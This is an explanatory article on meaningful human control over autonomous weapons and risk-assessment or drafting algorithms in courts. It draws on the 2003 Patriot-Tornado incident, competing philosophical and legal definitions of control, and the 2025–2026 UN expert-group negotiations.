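# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and algorithmic decisions in courts

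## Weapons that choose targets and algorithms that advise judges

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real, not merely formal, control over machine actions that have grave consequences. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. People have made a similar demand about courts, where judges in bail, sentencing and parole cases consult algorithms that estimate how a defendant will behave. Newer software can also summarise a file or draft a ruling. States, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the human must know, decide and be able to stop to have such control.

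On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, as The Register (2004) reported from the official British summary. Both crew members died. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament, listed several contributory factors, including the failure of the Tornado's identification transponder and the broad classification criteria in the Patriot's software. According to an extract from the summary in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on an aviation forum, the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and an aircraft descending to land without a transponder reply fitted them. The British Board of Inquiry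 thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The second case is invented, but its risk scores follow from published rules. Police arrest a 21-year-old man for a non-violent offence. He already has a charge pending, one conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious crime) and one missed court date in the past two years. He has never served a jail or prison sentence. The judge deciding on his release has a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment tool that American courts use before trial. It gives him 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court and 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, with no flag for violence. The judge hears both lawyers, looks at the scores and sets bail.

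### How a weapon selects and engages

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar signal. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the measurements with a target profile, which is a general description of the kind of thing the user wants to hit, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. When the measurements match the profile, the weapon applies force.

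Autonomous weapons don't need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Its list also includes certain loitering munitions, which wait over an area for a target, and the close-in guns and active protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles.

The user of such a weapon chooses a target description, and anything that fits it can set the weapon off. Where and when that happens depends on what comes within range of the sensors. A profile built on the sonar signature of an enemy submarine will seldom fit a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also fit trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Some missiles and torpedoes also work this way. The ICRC (2016) noted that the crew fires them into an area, where on-board sensors then select a specific target. The larger the area and the longer the weapon stays active,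 the more can change between activation and strike. Enemy deception adds to the uncertainty, as does machine learning if it lets the weapon's behaviour change after activation.

The *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human operator sets the target's parameters. It was produced by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE presumably included systems with human-set parameters because tighter parameters reduce the number of things that might be hit but do not single one out.

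Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the definition allows. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time, with the exception of mines, which are an older technology. The ICRC also sees a trend towards using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more situations.

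### Drones, target proposals and the loop

A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon merely because it has no one aboard, since, as Anews points out, a human operator may make all the decisions about targets and force. An aircraft that navigates by itself, or that stays locked on a target somebody has already chosen, also falls outside the ICRC's definition. Decision-support software does too, because it sorts information or proposes targets but leaves the attack to a person.

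The Patriot of 2003 is closer to this last group. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew fired while following its procedures and rules of engagement. The "autonomous mode" described by FlightGlobal (2004) concerned the battery's communications equipment, not whether the weapon fired by itself.

Engineers and lawyers classify these arrangements by the human's place in a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, as the Patriot crew and the bail judge do. A human on the loop watches the system and can stop it, as the supervisor of a close-in gun does. A human out of the loop can do neither once the system is active, like a soldier who has buried a mine and left.

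The labels do not specify how much the person understands or checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It is hard to tell from the findings whether it played a part in Kuwait. The American investigators stressed that the crew had followed its rules, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* listed firing doctrine, crew training and the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles among the contributory factors. Both can be true, since a crew can follow its rules fully even when those rules require too little.

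### The legal judgement behind an attack

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, keep civilian harm low and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

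The facts on which these rules depend can change within seconds. A requisitioned civilian truck is a military objective only while it serves the army. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so whether a man stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target depends on whether he wants to sell them or to help the enemy. In another example from the ICRC, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it.

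A commander who chooses a target at a known time and place can ask these questions about that target, but the ICRC argues that one who activates an autonomous weapon has to answer them beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period of its operation. It concludes that this is possible only under strict limits, and that using such weapons against people is difficult if not impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction.

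The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty and acknowledges that states differ on what the existing rules require. A key question is when an "attack" begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, which would mean that person must have finished the legal assessment by then. If it begins only when an object triggers the weapon, the law would seem to require a judgement when nobody may be there to make it.

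### How a court risk score is built

*A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* traces the PSA to Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, which built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. In most places staff look up nine factors in local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness*. Software then adds up points. The tables in the same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give this result for the man of 21:

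| His record | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

If he had been 23, his new-arrest total would have dropped to 5 points and his score to 4. Without the pending charge, which no court has yet decided, the total would have been 4 points and the score 3. That charge adds more points to the new-arrest total than any other factor. The weights appear to be results from logistic regression, a method that estimates how far each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, rounded to whole numbers (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, *Man and Machine*).

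Before scores can lead to a recommendation, each jurisdiction must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*. Two counties could therefore respond differently to the same person with the same scores. Judges may depart from the matrix, and they also consider other factors, including the lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances, according to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) also requires courts that use the tool to show all nine answers and keep the three results separate.

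COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe (now Equivant), is harder to look into. It is a family of scales, some for bail and others for sentencing and supervision. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) gives the form of one pretrial scale:

raw score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

Here a is a constant, each x is a recorded fact about the defendant and each w is its weight. The eight facts are pending charges, the category of the most serious current offence, past jail terms of more than 30 days, missed hearings, arrests while on pretrial release, history of drug abuse, time in the neighbourhood and employment. The company publishes the list of facts but discloses the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders. It fitted the model to 2,831 felony defendants from one county in Michigan, all of whom had at some point been free before trial. Unlike the PSA,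 the scale counts missed hearings and new felony arrests as one outcome, so a judge cannot tell from a high score which of the two to expect.

The software next turns the raw score into a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group called the norm group. In Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. On the pretrial scale of that time, the guide put the top of the seventh decile at a raw score of 3.86, so a defendant with 3.8 was rated medium risk and one with 3.9 high risk. An 8 means that the person scored higher than roughly 70 per cent of the norm group, not that any outcome has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The guide also warns that in a group of unusually violent offenders, even a low decile need not indicate a low risk of violence.

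Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts. They write the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is what only a person in the courtroom can notice, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Whether U improves the judge's predictions more than ε worsens them is an empirical question, as is the accuracy of the scores.

Language models do not fit this scheme well. A risk score has a short, fixed list of inputs and a numerical output, which researchers can later compare with what released defendants did. A language model takes in almost any kind of text and generates new text from patterns learned in training. If it summarises a file, it influences which facts the judge notices. If it drafts a ruling, it supplies the reasons as well as the result, and the judge may find it easier to sign the draft than to rethink the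 reasoning. If it decided the case, the judge would have nothing left to do. Its output is also harder to check than a risk score. Courts record missed court dates, but the legal correctness of an opinion is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, intrinsically difficult to measure.

### Where weapons and courts meet and part

In both domains the state uses force against people, by killing them or locking them up. The law in both requires a judgment about a particular person or object, but the machine sorts by class. The target profile describes a type of vehicle. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, notes that COMPAS compares a defendant with a similar group and does not predict the specific likelihood that he will reoffend. Somebody has to define the class in advance, whether by setting the line between medium and high risk or by setting the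 Patriot's missile criteria, and the judge or the crew usually sees only the result. A human official must nevertheless answer for what follows. The GGE's text rules out transferring responsibility to machines, and the Wisconsin court reviewed the sentencing judge's use of discretion.

The first difference is how much time people have to decide. A crew that believes a missile is approaching can hardly delay its decision, and some weapons engage too fast for anyone to intervene. Bail hearings can be rushed too, but a judge can question counsel or request a missing record.

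Armed forces also face an adversary trying to make the machine fail by hacking it, feeding it false signals or hiding from its sensors. For this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Defendants have a motive to look harmless, and the full COMPAS questionnaire includes a scale meant to detect dishonest answers. But most of the inputs to a pretrial score come from official records, and the defence contests them openly.

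Courts give reasons for their decisions, which makes an appeal possible. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge cited his COMPAS result as one of the grounds for refusing probation, so he could challenge its use. He obtained two further hearings, called an expert witness and took the case to the state's highest court, which ruled against him because the judge had given other, independent grounds. Abrahamson's concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* would have judges put a meaningful process of reasoning about such tools on the record. Nobody owes the target of a strike a statement of reasons beforehand. The inquiries into the Tornado established why it was lost, but their findings could at most protect later crews.

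The most important difference is that court decisions can be partly reversed. A higher court can free a prisoner or order a new sentence, but it cannot give back the months already served. Courts can therefore rely on later correction to make up for some failures of control at the moment of decision. A lethal strike cannot be undone, so human control can protect the person in danger only if it works before the weapon hits.

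## What meaningful human control requires

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted his statement with a more permissive Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011. According to the note, it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a person, and this would be legal provided the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 is a British group that campaigns on the law of weapons. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the phrase "meaningful human control".

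Article 36 argued that "human control" alone is too easy to promise. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters for its mission, so every weapon already meets a loose definition of the term. The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack. The operator and planners need information about the target area, why a particular object came up as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

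"Meaningful human control" had become a central theme of the Geneva talks by 2014 (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. In a briefing on British policy, Article 36 (2015) explained that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Its background paper for the Geneva delegates (Article 36, 2016) repeated this premise and added a second, that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The word "meaningful" therefore excludes arrangements in which a human sets the parameters and leaves the rest to the machine, as well as those in which a human stays at the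 console but only presses the button when prompted.

### Three accounts of control

The fullest account from the campaigning side came in a briefing paper by Heather Roff, then a research fellow in politics at Oxford, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, named four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Reliability includes failing without catastrophe, and transparency means that a practical user, as opposed to an ideal user in a laboratory, can understand how the system works.
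- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A human acts in time, while the information is still relevant, and there is a potential for timely intervention afterwards.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

These elements come in degrees. Roff and Moyes ask for a "sufficient" amount of each and accept that choosing the threshold will be political. "Timely" intervention may mean within picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and on how much harm an error would do, and another system may carry it out.

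Roff and Moyes infer from the law of armed conflict, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level. One attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but a weapon may not proceed to the next attack until a human orders it to. Article 36 feared that autonomy would otherwise broaden the idea of "an attack" until a single approval covered a whole campaign. It therefore treats a larger area or a longer period of operation as a loss of control, though the area can be larger at sea than on land because there is less to confuse a sensor.

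Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They started from what campaigners said and from the weapons that armed forces already use, and arrived at three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, to ensure effective control over its use. A Just Security article on the same research lists the worries behind these components: an accountability gap, the off-loading of moral responsibility for killing, and weapons that run out of control on the battlefield.

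The two accounts overlap a good deal, but Roff and Moyes treat accountability as part of control, while Horowitz and Scharre treat it as something control helps to secure. Horowitz and Scharre do not mention stopping a weapon after launch in any of their components. They also did not present their definition as a demand. In a statement to the Geneva meeting, CNAS (2015) left open whether the concept was useful and whether states should adopt it.

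The Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked in 2018 what control people must have over a machine to be responsible for what it does. They based their answer on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise it, a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that recognises and responds to reasons for and against acting. Someone whose arm jerks in a seizure fails this test, because no reason could have kept the arm still. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to mechanisms that lie partly outside the person, in software and hardware. They turned responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and replaced ownership with one called tracing.

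Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate both conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. To be under meaningful control, it must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

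In 2003, the Patriot missile system failed to track its crew's reason to spare friendly aircraft. It gave a Tornado jet the same classification as a missile, although the difference between the two was what mattered most to the crew.

A system can also track some reasons and miss others. In later work described by Baum and colleagues, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio separated proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the norms of a role. A self-driving car may track every proximal reason by braking and merging perfectly, yet fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

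### A button and a light

Suppose an air-defence operator sits in a closed cabin with a button and a light. Software switches the light on when a radar return matches a target profile. Whenever the light comes on, she presses the button, which launches a missile. She is in the loop, because the system cannot fire without her.

By Roff and Moyes's criteria, the technology is predictable and reliable if the light comes on when the profile matches and stays off otherwise. But the arrangement fails their requirement for information, because the operator doesn't know what the missile is meant to achieve or what else is in the sky. Pressing the button doesn't make up for this, because Roff and Moyes want the human action to connect what people know about the situation with the use of the weapon, and she lacks that knowledge. An inquiry could hold her to account, but there is little she could have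 done better, apart from refusing to press the button.

The arrangement also fails by Horowitz and Scharre's components. The operator acts consciously, but her decision is not informed and she cannot judge whether the strike is lawful. Even perfect testing and training would not make up for this. Both accounts suggest a similar remedy, which is to give her the radar picture, civilian flight plans and enough time to compare them. Operators may still not use this information because of automation bias, which is a separate issue.

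The tracking and tracing conditions give a less settled answer. If the system is the whole cabin, including the operator, her reasons don't affect what it does, since she would press the button even if she had misgivings. But if the people who wrote the target profile made sure the light stays off for airliners, the system's behaviour does depend on their reason for sparing airliners, and one of them may understand the system well enough to answer for it. The arrangement could then satisfy both conditions even though the operator contributes nothing. Anyone who finds this absurd has to count the operator's reasons among the relevant ones. The answer therefore depends on whose reasons count, which Baum and colleagues note the original theory does not settle.

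### A mine, a missile and an unread draft

A landmine fails the tracking condition almost completely. The soldier's reasons for laying it affect where it goes but not what it does afterwards. It will explode under an enemy patrol, a surrendering soldier or a farmer after the peace treaty. The tracing condition is easy to satisfy, at least at first, so someone can be held responsible for the mine even though nobody controls it any longer. The soldier who laid it knows what it does, and an officer gave the order.

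Roff and Moyes's elements lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. A mine is predictable, usually reliable and about as transparent as a weapon can be, but the information used to place it becomes outdated and nobody can intervene in time. Horowitz and Scharre's components are harder to apply because they describe the operator at the moment of decision. An engineer who lays well-tested mines in a fenced strip after a careful survey might meet all three that day. The components would exclude the mine only if "effective control over the use of the weapon" included the power to switch it off.

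Whether a homing missile is under meaningful human control depends on where the crew fires it. Suppose a ship's crew launches one at an enemy vessel. The missile follows the vessel if it turns, so it tracks the crew's proximal reason, which is to hit that vessel. It does not track the crew's reasons to spare the vessel if it surrenders after launch, or to spare a ferry that gives off a stronger signal. Those reasons will hardly ever come up during a one-minute flight over empty water, but they may well come up if the missile searches a busy strait for a quarter of an hour. The same missile can therefore be under meaningful control in the first case but not in the second, which agrees with Article 36's rule about area and duration.

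Article 36 recognised in 2013 that people defend ship-mounted anti-missile guns by arguing that the operator understands the sensor and limits where and for how long it works. It objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. In 2016 it suggested that a power to intervene may be necessary for weapons that operate over longer periods, so a missile with a short flight could meet the standard for meaningful human control without one. Homing missiles pose even less difficulty for Horowitz and Scharre, who thought that a usable definition has to account for how armed forces have used weapons to date.

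Suppose a judge signs a bail ruling drafted by a language model without reading it. The ruling doesn't track the judge's reasons, because it would have been the same even if the judge had thought the defendant's new job a strong reason for release. If the model applies the statute faithfully, the ruling may still track the distal reasons of the legislature, much as the light in the cabin may track those of the people who wrote the profile. The signature identifies the judge, and it seems fair to blame a judge for not reading the ruling. But tracing also requires somebody who understands the system, and it fails if the judge does not know that language models can invent precedents.

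Horowitz and Scharre wrote only about weapons, but Roff and Moyes present their elements as principles for technology in general, so a court can use them too. A judge who signs a draft ruling without reading it lacks accurate information, just like the operator in the cabin. Roff and Moyes's flexible notion of timeliness helps the court, though, because a prompt appeal could count as an intervention by another human. How much it helps depends on how long the defendant waits in jail. If the judge reads the file, forms a view and rewrites whatever in the draft conflicts with it, the ruling does track the judge's reasons, regardless of who wrote the first draft.

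### Too vague to apply?

Many states and scholars have complained that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that even supporters of the requirement have not settled what it demands. According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

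Article 36 replied in 2016 that critics fixate on the adjective. It argued that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" control would also leave open what a human has to know and do, and that "meaningful" marks what states still have to work out. This is a fair defence of the word, but in making it Article 36 concedes that the word alone decides no case. The definitions offered since then have common elements, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists, drawing on the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof and another author: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening and enough time to use it, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework of accountability over the system's whole life.

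The definitions don't set a threshold. Roff and Moyes admit that "sufficient" is hard to specify in detail, and that nobody has settled in practical terms how far apart in space and time two strikes can be and still belong to one attack. That is a serious gap in a proposal built on control over individual attacks. But a vague standard can still be useful. Commanders already have to judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive" without being given a number. Some cases, such as the landmine and the button, are clear on most accounts, and the dispute is about weapons like the missile in the strait.

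### Control spread over a process

Ekelhof has raised a different objection, that control over a strike is spread across the whole targeting process rather than held by whoever releases the weapon. Analysts gather intelligence, planners choose the target and the weapon, lawyers advise, and a commander approves. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at given coordinates may know less about the target than any of them. Many ordinary air strikes would therefore fail a definition that required full understanding from the person releasing the weapon.

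Article 36 and Roff and Moyes accept most of this. They describe different people acting at different points, and they count design, maintenance and later investigation as part of control. They insist only that the information come together somewhere, so that a human can make an informed judgement about the particular attack. They would not accept orders at the operational or strategic level as enough. Tracing is more permissive, since the person who understands and answers for the system can be anywhere in the chain.

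The objection is right about how armed forces work, and it rules out any test that considers only the decision to fire. But dividing the work can also leave an essential task undone. In the Patriot case, some people set the criteria and the crew followed procedure, but nobody established that this particular object was a missile. To tell whether a process is under human control, one has to identify who in it could have noticed the mistake in time and had the authority to act on it.

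### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would abandon the phrase "meaningful human control". They define it as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene in what the system does, and they argue that this fits military practice badly because an enemy will jam the link between operator and machine, and waiting for a human loses the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates.

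They illustrate the idea with an invented story. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly covered route, and to send back a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour. The commander approves afterwards.

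Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. But it is a poor argument for controlling weapons the same way, because the limit failed to hold when the machine was out of contact and approval came only later, which would be no use after a mistaken strike. A weapon that loses its link could hold fire instead, at some military disadvantage. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mission command does not fully apply to machines. They follow an earlier assessment in which mutual trust between commander and subordinate does not apply at all, while shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in part.

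The dispute is narrower than the new vocabulary suggests. The objection applies to definitions that require constant supervision, but neither Horowitz and Scharre nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that. A machine that keeps to a commander's intent is tracking distal reasons. Baum and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents that carry out office tasks. The user sets rules, values and conditions for when the agent should check back, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They present this as a way to achieve meaningful human control that complements direct intervention rather than replacing it.

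### Whose reasons, and which ones?

One objection to tracking concerns a commander who wants to kill every inhabitant of a village and has a weapon that does exactly that. If tracking means responding to whatever reasons the people in charge have, the weapon meets the condition, and the massacre is under meaningful human control. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which count for or against an act. Perhaps a system should have to track normative reasons.

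One reply is that the definition speaks of relevant moral reasons, and the commander's are not among them. This gets rid of the village but has an awkward consequence. A weapon that disobeyed the commander and spared the inhabitants would then meet the tracking condition better than one that obeyed, and a machine that overrules its user is a strange example of control. Another reply keeps the two questions apart. The commander does control the weapon, which is why he is guilty, and the laws of war condemn what he does with it. This seems to me the cleaner way

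 to describe weapons, although it means that meaningful control guarantees much less than its supporters sometimes hope.

The case for normative reasons is stronger in court. A judge is supposed to apply the law, whatever his private preferences. If a biased judge wants to jail a defendant but the drafting software follows the statute, most people would want the ruling to follow the statute. But the court would still need someone to decide whether the software applies the statute correctly, which again raises the question of whose understanding the system follows.

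### Attempts to measure control

Some authors have tried to give officials a way to check for meaningful human control. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considers how states could evaluate a weapon's capacity for meaningful control when they review the legality of new weapons. Both would assess a weapon on its design and intended use. Researchers on automated driving have gone further and tested drivers, who remain legally responsible for cars that partly steer themselves.

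Earlier driving studies relied on crash analyses or user interviews. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) set out to compare what drivers do with how much control they feel they have. They based their questionnaire on four properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and others had derived from tracking and tracing. First, the system has a defined domain of morally acceptable operation. Second, the human and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. Third, the human has the ability and authority to control the outcome. Fourth, each action of the machine links to a human who is aware of being responsible. The experiment left out the first property because it was the same in all automated drives.

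Twenty-four people from the student and research community at Delft drove a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h, the drivers had no pedals, and they had to overtake slower traffic on a two-way road. After one manual drive, each person did eight automated ones of under two minutes. In four, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other four, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. In every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, whom the car would have hit unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers in advance that the system might fail.

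With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure, used less maximum force and kept a longer time margin to the motorcyclist. George and colleagues also predicted 15 relationships between instrument measurements and drivers' reports, but the data confirmed only one, that the more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of sufficient control.

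George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary evidence for their method, because the group of drivers was small and uniform. With 15 predictions and 24 people, the study could also have missed real but modest effects. It measured perceived control, and the reversed result is a reason not to treat a driver's confidence as proof that the driver is in control. The confirmed result is another, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to anybody, so drivers who felt that the car understood them were mistaken.

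## What states say human control of a weapon requires

Governments have taken a more practical approach to the control of weapons than philosophers. They ask what a person must be able to do before and after activating an autonomous weapon for its attacks to be lawful. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the GGE adopted a report on this question by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report calls for "control and human judgement", but the countries that agreed to it still disagree about what that involves.

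### Control of the weapon, its effects or the decision to use it

In 2025 the Chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people must always exercise control while a weapon selects and engages a target. He suggested they might do so earlier, for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts, contains the delegations' answers from the last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

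Israel required the least of the person using the weapon. It said people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its operating limits, plan its mission and decide to activate it. It denied that IHL requires a human to determine the legality of each use, arguing that the law requires a lawful outcome but lets armed forces choose how to reach it.

The ICRC also accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. But it argued that users must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules require them to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A commander could meet this standard with a weapon that nobody can call back, provided there is nothing within its reach that would be unlawful to hit.

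Ireland and Norway wanted human control to continue after a weapon is activated. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to apply their judgement to the weapon throughout its operation. Norway explained that somebody must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, but that this did not mean constant direct control. It relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. The article requires attackers to take constant care. The United Kingdom cited the same article to show that the law requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Both readings have a basis in the article, because its rule of precaution applies before and during an attack.

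Even Ireland and Norway did not ask for constant control, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Pakistan's delegate attributed it to the difference between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a commander who plans diligently has done enough, even if the weapon then does something nobody could have stopped. If it also requires capacity, diligent planning is not enough when people cannot restrain the weapon.

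### The American standard

The United States bases its national standard on judgement. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the context, and that a person can exercise judgement without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

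The 2023 version requires senior officials to review and approve a weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. Before the armed forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

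The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews, mainly operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. A lot depends on the reviewers, because the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgement is appropriate.

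### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked through several drafts, which the UN's disarmament office lists by date (UNODA, 2026). The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons through a list of measures.

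One measure in the draft requires a human within a responsible chain of command to assess the legal obligations, especially regarding how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft does not specify whether this human must be the person who activates the weapon, or how soon before the attack they must make the assessment. It also calls for due regard to ethical considerations. Israel found the combination of command, law and ethics confusing and wanted to keep only the sentence on command.

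Another measure limits the scale of the operation. The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The draft gives no figures for these limits, which the ICRC presented as a reason not to weaken the measure further. The ICRC also noted that the 2026 wording required users to be able to set such limits, but not necessarily to set them every time.

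During the last session the Chair proposed wording that left out the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it, though Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covered it. Norway argued that if a weapon needs new authorisation after a certain number of strikes, its results are more likely to match what the commander intended. Authorisation would also give someone a chance to notice a mistake before the weapon repeats it.

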